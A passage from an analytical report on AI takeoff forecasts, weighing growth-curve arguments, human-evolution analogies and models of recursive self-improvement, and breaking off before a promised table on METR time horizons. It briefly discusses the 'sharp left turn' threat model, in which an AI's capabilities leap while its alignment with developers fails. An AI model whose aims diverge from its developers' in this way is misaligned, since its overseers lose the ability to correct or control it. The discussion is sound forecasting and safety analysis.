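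The low limits he forecast have also proved inaccurate. In 2005 he put the limit for internet use at 72% of Americans, and expected use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a while at 33%. More than 90% of Americans now use the internet, as do well over half of people elsewhere. He also expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold from its 2012 level, which was about 3 billion for a large processor. Processors with more than 50 billion were on sale by 2021. The mathematics of S-curves gives good reason to expect growth to end, but not to predict when or at what level.

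Kurzweil accepts that each method follows an S-curve and relies on the next method to take over. Modis answers that such a series has a ceiling of its own. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and then there were none left to find. Computing must also have a ceiling, because physics limits it. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says Kurzweil knows this and expects his trends to continue until they reach physical limits. Kurzweil and Modis therefore disagree about how distant the ceiling is, and no one can determine that from the early part of a curve.

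Modis tried to use his 28 milestones to choose between an exponential and an S-curve. He had no direct measure of change, so he assumed that all milestones were equally important and divided that importance by the time until the next one. His measure of change is therefore just the inverse of the gap between milestones. The exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009 and 2015, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. The S-curve put them in 2033 and 2078. The exponential forecast has clearly failed, though Kurzweil had already rejected extrapolations of that kind. The S-curve forecast is hard to test because many people would now count large language models as a milestone, a decade earlier than it predicted, and there is no rule for deciding whether they qualify.

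### Chollet's steady progress

Chollet (2012), who created the neural-network software Keras, accepts in *The Singularity is not coming* that the resources devoted to science have grown enormously. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900 and then rose about tenfold every 50 years. Yet he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years.

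In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he applied this to AI. Books, computers and scientific institutions already form a system that improves its own ability to solve problems, and he considers its progress "measurably linear". He thinks improving one part of such a system makes another part the bottleneck, so better brains would not cause an explosion either.

Chollet's explanation for science is that the first people in a field take the best discoveries. He simulated a field of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty from 0 to 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 units of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that add up to the most importance within that limit. Chollet concluded that contributions fall exponentially from one researcher to the next, so linear progress requires exponential growth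 in resources.

The three results he reports don't fit that conclusion. In an exponential decline, each value is the same fraction of the one before. His results are closer to a rule in which total importance grows with the square root of the number of researchers.

| Researcher | Chollet's simulation | Exponential decline | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 801 | 801 | 801 |
| Second | 310 | 310 | 332 |
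| Third | 246 | 120 | 255 |

Under the square-root rule, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times as much, so exponential growth in their number still gives exponential progress, at half the growth rate, until the field begins to run out of discoveries. The simulation therefore supports the claim that discoveries get harder, but not that progress is linear.

Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Chollet had written that no complex real-world system keeps multiplying by a constant factor, and Yudkowsky offered world output as a counterexample. Output can keep growing only if every necessary input keeps up or people find a way round it. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looks linear, but he blamed bureaucracy more than the difficulty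 of the problems.

He also denied that civilisation's record sets a limit for machines. He guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress only fifty times, because their experiments would still need computing time. Even with that severe bottleneck, the acceleration would be very large. Neither his factor of fifty nor Chollet's assumption that bottlenecks cancel the whole gain was based on data.

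In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the entrepreneur Florent Crivello adds other measures, the growth of world population and of output per person over 500 years. He also uses Sagan's calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, so that farming begins 28 seconds before midnight on 31 December and industry about half a second before. Population and output are real measurements, but the calendar has the same fault as Kurzweil's chart, because Crivello looks more closely at each later period and finds new events there. He concedes that change looks fairly slow on the scale of a single life.

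### How the measure decides the answer

Computer chess shows that the same progress can be linear by one measure and exponential by another. According to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, exponential improvements in inputs such as computing speed have produced only linear gains in playing strength, which is usually measured by rating. A player rated 400 points above its opponent can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. If programs gain 50 rating points a year, a new program has odds of about ten to one against a program from eight years earlier and a hundred to one against one from sixteen years earlier. These odds grow exponentially even though the rating rises by the same amount each year.

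| Measure | Pattern |
|---|---|
| World output | Exponential or faster over the long run, slower since about 1970 |
| Number of scientists | Exponential in the twentieth century |
| Importance of discoveries in physics, in Chollet's judgement | About the same in each half-century |
| Chess programs' ratings | Linear |
| Odds that a new chess program beats an old one | Exponential |

The CITP post then discusses the possibility that designing better machines is like playing better chess. If the speed of improvement depended on the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, raising that intelligence from 10 to 10,000 units would make improvement only four times faster, and there would be no explosion. But this result also depends on the units, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

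In an interview for AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet rejects counts of published papers as a measure of scientific progress because they reflect how many people work in science. He prefers to add up the significance of the discoveries in each period, which is closer to what most people mean by progress. He has since cited a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. Unlike Kurzweil's lists, which are biased towards recent events, such judgements are biased towards older discoveries, because the significance of recent ones may not be clear for decades.

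World output has a different weakness as an answer to Chollet, because it grows with population even if nobody discovers anything. Productivity is a better test, and Philippon's finding that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year is closer to Chollet's view. A forecaster therefore has to choose a measure that matches the question. Predicting how soon machines will do a certain job, for example, requires a record of performance at that job rather than the number of transistors or the importance of discoveries in physics.

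### Where the two claims stand

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive around 2045. The long improvement in computing is the best-supported part of his theory, and progress in AI since 2005 has fit his view better than the view of those who expected it to stall. But the law is supposed to apply well beyond computers, and it has failed a clear test on life expectancy. In an essay from about 2001, Kurzweil expected that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. In the United States, it rose by about two years over that decade.

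According to The Decoder, Chollet now stresses systems that adapt themselves while working on an unfamiliar problem, and he credits this approach with major progress since 2024. Earlier, he used his ARC test, a set of abstract puzzles that people find easy, to show how far large models such as GPT-4.5 lagged behind. But a percentage score on such a test can't show whether ability is growing linearly or exponentially, because it can't exceed 100. Chollet's claim about linear progress also concerns science as a whole, so the relevant test is whether the rate of important discoveries keeps rising once machines do much of the research.

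## What the rise of humans implies about jumps in machine ability

Industrial history can't show what better minds would add, because people's inherited brains hardly changed while their machines improved. Forecasters who want such evidence usually look to the origin of humans. Our ancestors and those of chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, within the last 0.2% of the history of life. Humans have since reached the Moon and now number some eight billion, compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

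Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Those who expect a fast takeoff, lasting months or less, often point out that a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. They argue that if such a small difference had such large effects, a modest improvement to an AI system might too. Hanson disagreed in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as farming and industry had, with each invention making others possible.

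The argument rests on a single species, and on a planet where apes never became intelligent, nobody would be there to discuss it. The step from ape to human may therefore have been extremely unlikely, even though it happened here. Yudkowsky answers this objection with an analogy to burglars who have five hours to pick five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. Nearly all of them fail, but the few who succeed will, on average, have spent about as long on each lock, however hard it was. Similarly, if intelligent life required several very unlikely steps, they should be spread across Earth's history, hundreds of millions of years apart. One is unlikely to have fallen in the few million years between apes and humans. This is a fair reason to think that the step from ape to human was not extremely unlikely, but it doesn't identify what changed.

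### Better brains or accumulated culture

Humans may have outstripped the other apes because individual humans reason better than individual chimpanzees, or because humans accumulate culture, so that each generation starts with what earlier ones learned. If better reasoning was the main cause, machines that reason better than people might outstrip us in the same way. But if the main cause was culture, there may be no similar gain left for machines, since they already have access to our libraries.

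Vinding (2020) takes the second view in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* and calls the gap in understanding and technology a "zero-to-one difference" that cannot be repeated. A species can go from having no cumulative culture to having some only once.

Yudkowsky accepts that part of our advantage comes from numbers and communication. No single human brain could discover electricity and put it to use, and whatever we credit to writing we can't also credit to larger brains. But an animal needs certain abilities before it can make much use of culture. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, and doubts that they would understand linear algebra even after a million years. The results of raising real chimpanzees in human homes support his view. These chimpanzees hear speech and get patient teaching, and some learn many signs, but human children overtake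 them within a few years.

The gain therefore can't simply be divided between better brains and better transmission. Suppose an ape's technology scores 1. Better brains alone would raise the score to 2, and so would better transmission alone, but both together would raise it to 1,000. Nearly all the gain then depends on having both, so there is no correct answer to how much of it was due to brains.

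Even if communication was the threshold, Yudkowsky doubts that humans are most of the way across it. People pass on skills slowly, through speech and writing, whereas an AI system could make thousands of copies of itself and transfer thoughts between them. But he concedes that going from sharing nothing to sharing 1% of what individuals learn may multiply a society's abilities more than going from 1% to 99%. We can't settle this from the history of apes, because it includes no species that shares knowledge much better than we do.

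### How long each step took

Yudkowsky's main argument from the fossil record is that evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each gain in intelligence. He puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an ape that walked upright, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If each step had taken ten times as long as the one before, the step to *Homo sapiens* would have taken 32 million years. He concludes that an AI system improving itself may not need exponentially more effort for each gain either.

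Yudkowsky himself acknowledges that anthropologists named these fossils for other reasons, and that someone who picked different markers would get different intervals. We also don't know whether the two steps were equally large. Choosing milestones in hindsight also made Kurzweil's countdown chart unreliable, but Yudkowsky's argument depends much less on his milestones, since he claims only that progress did not slow down sharply.

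He falls back on continuous evidence such as brain size, which he says grew steadily or with a moderate acceleration. *Australopithecus* had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres some three million years ago, compared with about 650 two million years ago and 1,350 today. Growth rose from 200 cubic centimetres per million years to 350, but the percentage rate stayed at about 44% per million years. Neither calculation shows a slowdown, but both measure brain size rather than mental ability.

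A related argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains would have shrunk as they became better organised, because less tissue could have done the same work. They grew instead, so the benefit of additional brain tissue must still have outweighed the energy it used. Yudkowsky grants that this may have stopped being true recently.

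The weakest part of the argument is that it measures effort in years. Once hominids relied on intelligence to survive, competition among them probably depended more on intelligence and less on strength, so each generation may have undergone more selection for intelligence than earlier ones had. Progress could then have stayed steady even as the returns on selection fell. Yudkowsky replies that returns can't have fallen very far, because a mutation with only a tiny advantage rarely spreads. But his formula measures advantage by number of offspring, and if people preferred mates who seemed slightly cleverer, small gains in intelligence could have brought large gains in offspring. He acknowledges this possibility and thinks it would lower his estimate somewhat.

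He also argues that if returns fell sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with us, just as many animals are poisonous. This is less convincing, because there were close competitors. Neanderthals died out only about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into their territory. The present gap between humans and apes is this wide partly because our closest relatives died out.

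Yudkowsky adds that if engineers took eighty years to build an AI system equivalent to *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. The prediction assumes that machines acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did. But chess programs beat every human long before computers could hold a conversation, and Yudkowsky accepts that engineers might match *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything that resembles it. In that case, the fossil intervals would be weak evidence of how much work remained.

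### What natural selection favoured

In an influential 2018 reply, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the best version, and that slightly worse AI would already transform the world. On this view, machines should not leap suddenly from useless to extremely powerful. The rise of humans looks like a counterexample, since chimpanzees are only somewhat less intelligent than we are and have had almost no effect on the planet.

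He argues that natural selection on chimpanzees was not favouring technology, science or the accumulation of knowledge, because a chimpanzee's survival barely depends on such skills. Selection also can't favour a trait for its benefits to distant descendants, and it works mainly through advantages to individuals, who gain little by teaching others. When circumstances changed and these skills became useful, fairly simple changes could improve them quickly, producing a jump in abilities that selection had not previously favoured.

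Graphics chips provide a recent parallel. Their makers steadily improved how well they drew video games, because customers paid for that. But the chips' usefulness for training neural networks jumped from negligible to enormous within a few years around 2012, when researchers began to use them that way.

Christiano expects AI developers to aim for usefulness all along, so usefulness should improve smoothly. An AI at the "chimpanzee" stage would be much more useful than a real chimpanzee because its developers had designed it to be useful. This smooth path would still be very fast. According to *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?*, he proposed calling takeoff continuous if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the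 recent rate.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) examined whether selection really had overlooked culture. He considered three possible reasons why other apes lack advanced language, imitation and teaching, and guessed how likely each was to be the most important.

| Why other apes lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | Consequence for Christiano's reply |
|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful without more human-like reasoning and social skills | 40% | Weakens it |
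| It would be useful, but selection on individuals does not favour it | 45% | Supports it |
| It is too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | Weakens it |

A simple calculation supports the first row. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts for an average of 1 / (1 − *p*) people before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 people at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Steady improvement in copying therefore produces accelerating gains in how long knowledge survives. Similarly, an AI system might improve gradually and then become much more useful, even if its developers had aimed for usefulness from the start.

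Ngo also doubts that developers will avoid oversights of their own. Many researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of an early type in 1969. Developers also often train systems on whatever is easy to measure and hope that other skills follow. Ngo gave only a 30% probability to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. He calls these figures rough guesses, but Christiano's reply still depends on two uncertain claims, one about apes and one about developers.

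Christiano's argument is strongest where developers measure the ability that matters and reward it directly. It is much less reassuring about abilities that nobody is tracking, which by his reasoning are the most likely to jump.

### What animals lose when they die

In 2023, Quintin Pope, who also works on AI, gave a more specific account of the human jump. He was replying to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who predicts a "sharp left turn" in which some AI system's abilities leap across many fields at once but its alignment, the match between its aims and its developers' intentions, fails to follow. Soares's central analogy is human evolution, in which natural selection shaped apes to reproduce, but their descendants learned enough to invent contraception.

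Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the leap in human abilities had a cause that AI development lacks:

1. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. Only genes carry information to the next generation, and they change slowly.
2. Learning within a lifetime is far faster than genetic evolution.
3. Human culture let part of each generation's learning survive, so an existing but wasted capacity suddenly began to accumulate.
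4. AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning and then delete the result in order to adjust the design slightly. They spend most of their computing power on training a single large model and keep what it learns.
5. No comparable reserve is therefore waiting for someone to release it.

Pope illustrates the size of the reserve in humans by supposing that a brain makes two updates a second. That is about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, in which the species gets one genetic update. If only one ten-thousandth of the learning survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

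The ratio of 100,000 is a fragile estimate, not a measurement. It assumes that one update to a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection, although selection acts on every member of a population. The surviving fraction is also a guess, and most of what people learn duplicates what their neighbours learn. If only one part in ten million survived, culture would be about 120 times faster. Perreault's measurements of artefacts gave a ratio of less than six over a thousand years, though the width of a stone point is a poor measure of what its makers knew. Pope's argument depends only on the ratio being large.

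Pope's claim about machines has firmer support. Developers train most new models from scratch, which looks like the waste he describes in animals, but each leading model uses much more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, then all the earlier ones together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of that work would add little. Pope also cites a training method that used 10 to 40 times more computing power on an inner stage of learning than on the outer stage that adjusted it. Other researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner stage.

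Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks AI systems might speed up AI research, or gather new data for themselves much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly introduce a way of learning many times faster than everything before it.

### Whether anyone knows the cause

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected that Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals pass information to their young without genes. Parents teach or provide examples to imitate, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams for later generations. Kulveit also pointed to mirror neurons, which make up about 10% of the cells in some areas of monkeys' brains and respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. If animals already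 had the means to copy each other, it would be surprising if they had not evolved to use it, given how large the benefit would be.

Kulveit thinks the important event may have been the start of cultural evolution itself, a search by many brains at once that found fire, symbolic language and specialised labour. That start may have depended more on one particular innovation than on a better ability to copy. We can't tell from modern humans which came first, because genes have since adapted to culture for thousands of generations. Similarly, the gentleness of chihuahuas evolved during domestication and wasn't already latent in the wolves that became dogs.

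A commenter replied that none of these animal channels can carry general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. That is probably right, and mirror neurons are weak evidence, because monkeys have them but rarely imitate new actions. But the reply also supports Kulveit's argument. If the animals lacked only language, the rise of humans depended on a specific invention, and nobody can say in advance whether AI development has an equivalent. Pope's conclusion requires that we understand the human case well enough to know that its cause is absent from machines, and Kulveit shows that we don't.

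The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the logic of Pope's argument in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, we would surely think sudden jumps in AI less likely, so its actual rapid rise must make them at least somewhat more likely.

In a comment on that response, Pope put his argument in terms of probability. Suppose we start out 50% confident that learning systems have a general tendency to jump, and suppose this tendency would have made the human jump certain. After we see the jump, our confidence in the tendency should depend on how likely the jump would have been without it.

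| Probability of the human jump without a general tendency | Resulting belief in the tendency |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

Pope thinks that because learning was lost at death, a human jump was almost certain once culture began, which puts him near the bottom of the table. Mowshowitz is right that the rise of humans has no weight as evidence only if the probability of that jump was exactly 100%. But if it was 90%, the rise of humans should hardly change anyone's forecast. Kulveit's is a stronger objection to Pope's view, because someone who doesn't know what caused the jump has no basis for putting the probability that high.

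Mowshowitz also thinks Pope concedes too much with his exceptions. AI systems that improve AI research, or produce training data for their successors, resemble people who work out better ways to teach their children. If such systems could do a researcher's job at a computer's speed and in many copies, he expects research to accelerate by orders of magnitude. He compares this with earlier stages that lasted decades, centuries, millennia and so on, back to the origin of the universe. That series has the same fault as Kurzweil's chart, but his point about researchers doesn't depend on it.

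### Later jumps with the same brain

People with brains much like ours lived without farms for about 96% of our species' history. Economic growth therefore sped up with farming, and again with industry, long after the human brain had stopped growing.

This is a problem both for anyone who explains the human lead by individual reasoning alone and for the view that culture was a single threshold our ancestors crossed long ago. Yudkowsky asks why, if culture were a single threshold, the printing press brought gains that seem much larger than those from speech or writing.

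Pope's mechanism is consistent with the later jumps. On his figures, 99.99% of what each generation learned was still lost after culture began. Writing, printing and schools could have raised the share that survived from 0.01% to 1%, which would make cultural change a hundred times faster again. But this explanation weakens his conclusion about AI, because if humans released their reserve in several stages over many thousands of years, AI developers' having already released some of theirs doesn't show that little remains.

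### Learning that accumulates in machines

The most obvious place to look for a remaining reserve is in what AI systems do with the knowledge they gain in use. Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, a model from 2023, and then opening a new conversation to see whether it still knows it. It doesn't. A model used by millions of people may work out a great many things in a day, but unless someone saves the results and trains on them, it starts the next conversation without them. In this respect, it is more like the animals in Pope's argument than the AI development he describes.

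Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, similarly suggested in a comment under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a fast takeoff could begin when someone gets language models to keep learning on their own without going off course. He developed the idea two years later in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), which says that scientific progress requires people to produce and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. In his view, Pope explains how people pass on ideas but leaves out selection and open-ended accumulation.

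Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They receive no new data but come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense. AI systems could already improve in this way at chess, where the rules decide who has won, and at formal proofs, which a program can check. Business, law and military strategy have no such checker. Byrnes thinks human judgement allows progress there, and that this judgement improves with practice.

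He wrote in January 2025 that no publicly available model did all three things to a significant degree, though he allowed that unreleased ones might be starting to. A model could notice a mistake within a conversation, but it did not correct its permanent knowledge the way a person does, or the way scientists do when they revise a textbook. This claim is about the systems of early 2025 and doesn't show how hard the missing parts are to add.

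Sharing what machines learn also requires selection. Copying a trained model takes minutes and loses nothing, whereas a person needs decades to acquire an expert's knowledge. Combining the lessons of a thousand copies is harder, because each lesson may be wrong and the copies may disagree. Without a reliable way to choose among the lessons, sharing would spread errors as efficiently as discoveries. Byrnes cites the misleading AI-generated images that appeared in search results as an example of production without selection.

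Nobody knows how large this reserve is. Much of what a model works out for its users is already in its training data, and developers can save and reuse the rest a little at a time, so improvement would be gradual. It would be more sudden if the missing part were the ability to select good ideas, because a system that could reliably recognise its own good ideas could start to build on all of them at once.

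### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about machines, and some of these are open to testing.

| Main cause of the human rise | Prediction for AI | Evidence that would support the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Better individual reasoning | Small improvements in design bring very large gains, including above human level | A better model far outperforms the old one with the same information, tools and time |
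| Culture as a single threshold | Machines benefit from human culture but gain nothing comparable from sharing more | Groups of systems that share what they learn soon stop improving |
| Release of learning once lost at death | Jumps occur only where systems discard a great deal of useful learning | Lasting memory helps much more where systems previously kept nothing |
| A change in what selection favoured | Abilities that developers target improve smoothly, while neglected ones may jump | Sudden gains occur mostly on tasks that nobody was trying to improve |
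| Judgement combined with accumulation | Progress speeds up when systems can select and build on their own ideas | Systems keep improving for months in fields without an automatic checker |

With machines, researchers can separate causes that always came together in human history. They can keep the same model and let it accumulate notes from one task to the next, or they can use a better model with no notes. Larger gains from the better model would favour the explanation based on individual reasoning, and larger gains from the notes would favour culture. A large additional gain from doing both would suggest that the causes multiply each other, as they probably did in our ancestors.

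Such experiments would provide more evidence about AI than about apes. To learn about our ancestors, researchers would need to find out whether language, larger brains or better copying came first, which is hard because speech leaves no fossils. The rise of humans is good evidence that one lineage can gain a very large lead in a short stretch of evolutionary time, but poor evidence about how often that happens or how many years it would take in machines. This is because the human jump was sudden only by the standards of evolution, and our species took more than a quarter of a million years to start farming.

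## What short records can support in forecasts of machine intelligence

Researchers can now measure AI systems directly instead of drawing inferences from human evolution or the Industrial Revolution, but the best-known record covers only models released since 2019. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how far to trust such records in 2008. Hanson wanted to project past patterns forward, while Yudkowsky wanted to model their causes.

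### Reference classes and broken trends

Hanson relied on the outside view, which means forecasting a case from the record of similar cases without modelling its particular causes. In Yudkowsky's example, people predict fairly well when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year. They are too optimistic if they instead picture each trip to the shops, and picturing more detail makes their estimates worse.

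Hanson treated advanced AI as the start of his next growth mode, and in 2008 he expected the changeover to take a few years at most. He doubted that a small group could get far ahead by improving its own tools. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their exchanges, includes his example of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. By 1962 Engelbart understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make the team much faster at improving them, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round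 of work, and Engelbart's tools helped his engineers without making their brains any faster.

The outside view also requires a reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar, and it has no rule for choosing one. Kurzweil uses Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which implies steady, rapid progress. Hanson uses jumps in economic growth, which imply another abrupt jump. An online commenter whom Yudkowsky cites used beliefs that a new world was coming. None of these has come true, so this class implies that nothing will happen.

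Yudkowsky takes this disagreement as a sign that the new case is too different from the old ones. This Christmas is much like last Christmas, but self-improving machines may differ from farming more than farming differed from industry. He admits that people also disagree about causal models, and complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. But he argues that he can at least check a proposed cause against evidence.

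He also appeals to the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. In the United States, higher inflation had usually gone with lower unemployment while the central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to create jobs, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas argued that a trend may break when its causes change, so a forecaster should model whatever will stay the same.

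The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, is a physical example. Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out in steps, and after each step the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Fermi predicted that after the next step the number would keep rising, because he had calculated that each generation of neutrons would be larger than the last. Someone who had only the graph would have expected it to level off again. The actual factor was 1.0006, and the number doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands machine intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium.

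### When the researchers run on computers

Yudkowsky applied the critique to computer chips, whose speed had doubled about every 18 months while human engineers designed them. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, they would work twice as fast after the first doubling. The second doubling would then take 9 months and the third 4.5, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of 36 months. He doesn't believe these figures, but he expects research to go substantially faster once researchers can speed themselves up.

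Around 2001, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why Moore's law should keep its old pace once computers were a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chips might become harder to design as fast as machines became better at designing them. Yudkowsky replies that it would be a strange coincidence for the difficulty to rise just enough to offset this improvement at just that moment.

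A less dramatic result doesn't depend on a coincidence. Suppose designers spend half of the 18 months thinking and the other half waiting for factories and tests, and only the thinking speeds up.

| Doubling | All the work speeds up | Only the thinking speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 9 months | 13.5 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 11.3 months |
| Fourth | 2.3 months | 10.1 months |
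| Eventually | No time at all | 9 months each |

A long record of 18-month doublings by human engineers fits both columns equally well. To choose between them, a forecaster has to find out how designers spend their time.

Progress can also fall below its past trend. Developers have used four to five times more computing power each year to train their largest models, and much of the recent progress in AI depends on this growth. If electricity or money runs short, progress could slow even while machines become better at research.

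### Whether the loop sustains itself

A simple model of research lets us state the disagreement more exactly:

Ȧ/A = S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A is its growth rate and S is research effort. λ is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and if it is lower, extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once the level of technology has quadrupled.

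If machines do all the research and their effort grows in proportion to A, we can replace S with A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β. In the table, the first doubling of A always takes 12 months.

| λ | β | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 10.1 months | 8.5 months |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 12 months | 12 months |
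| 0.50 | 0.75 | 14.3 months | 17.0 months |

When technology and effort both grow steadily, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate this ratio for AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure technology by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. They use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, and assume that research effort has also tripled each year because staff and chips have both grown at about that rate. The ratio is then 1, which is the borderline value.

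Machines don't yet do all the research, so the paper follows a longer loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the research group Epoch AI combines many test scores into one scale. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e, about 2.718, adds about 6.5 points. The loop sustains an acceleration without any growth in staff or computing power if:

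ratio λ/β × rise in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

With a ratio of 1, each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. The paper compares this with reports from staff at the AI company Anthropic about its Claude models. In February 2025, studies had not found that AI clearly helped engineers. By the time Claude had gained 16 points, staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. That is about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough.

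A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. At 9% a point, the left side of the condition is about 0.56, so each gain in capability leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large. That gain leads to another in the same proportion, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. If staff and computing power kept growing as before, progress would settle at about 2.3 times its old pace. A doubling in the pace of progress is therefore not evidence that the loop can sustain itself.

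The conclusion also depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress goes into the formula. The paper lists several.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Ratio λ/β | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% a point is already enough. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, so the recent figure could be higher. It would be about 19% if AI gave no help during the first eight points and all of its help during the last eight. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than the paper assumes, which would lower the return to each unit of effort.

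Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a note for METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. They add that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The figures are more useful for showing which measurements matter than for deciding which side of the threshold we are on.

### Where the loop could stall

Researchers need both ideas and the computing power to run experiments, so a shortage of chips could hold back even very capable machines. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Staff and computing power grew together at these companies, which makes their effects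 hard to separate, as were the supposed causes of British industrialisation.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take 50 hours. If AI makes the second step almost instantaneous but can't speed up the first, training becomes only about twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, with progress accelerating until the steps AI hasn't sped up take most of the time.

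*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers say that agents take only the low-hanging fruit. A contest to train a small language model as fast as possible provides some evidence. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a heavily refined version. AI agents have made only small contributions so far, but METR's test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements.

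Some algorithmic progress may depend on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If better algorithms help mainly at larger scales, machines that invent them will gain less when the supply of chips stops growing. The Lucas critique also applies here, because all the estimates of algorithmic progress come from years when computing power was growing quickly.

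### Three doubling times from one series

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Its January 2026 update, "Time Horizon 1.1", gave three doubling times, each based on data from a different starting year. The last column of the table applies each one to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes.

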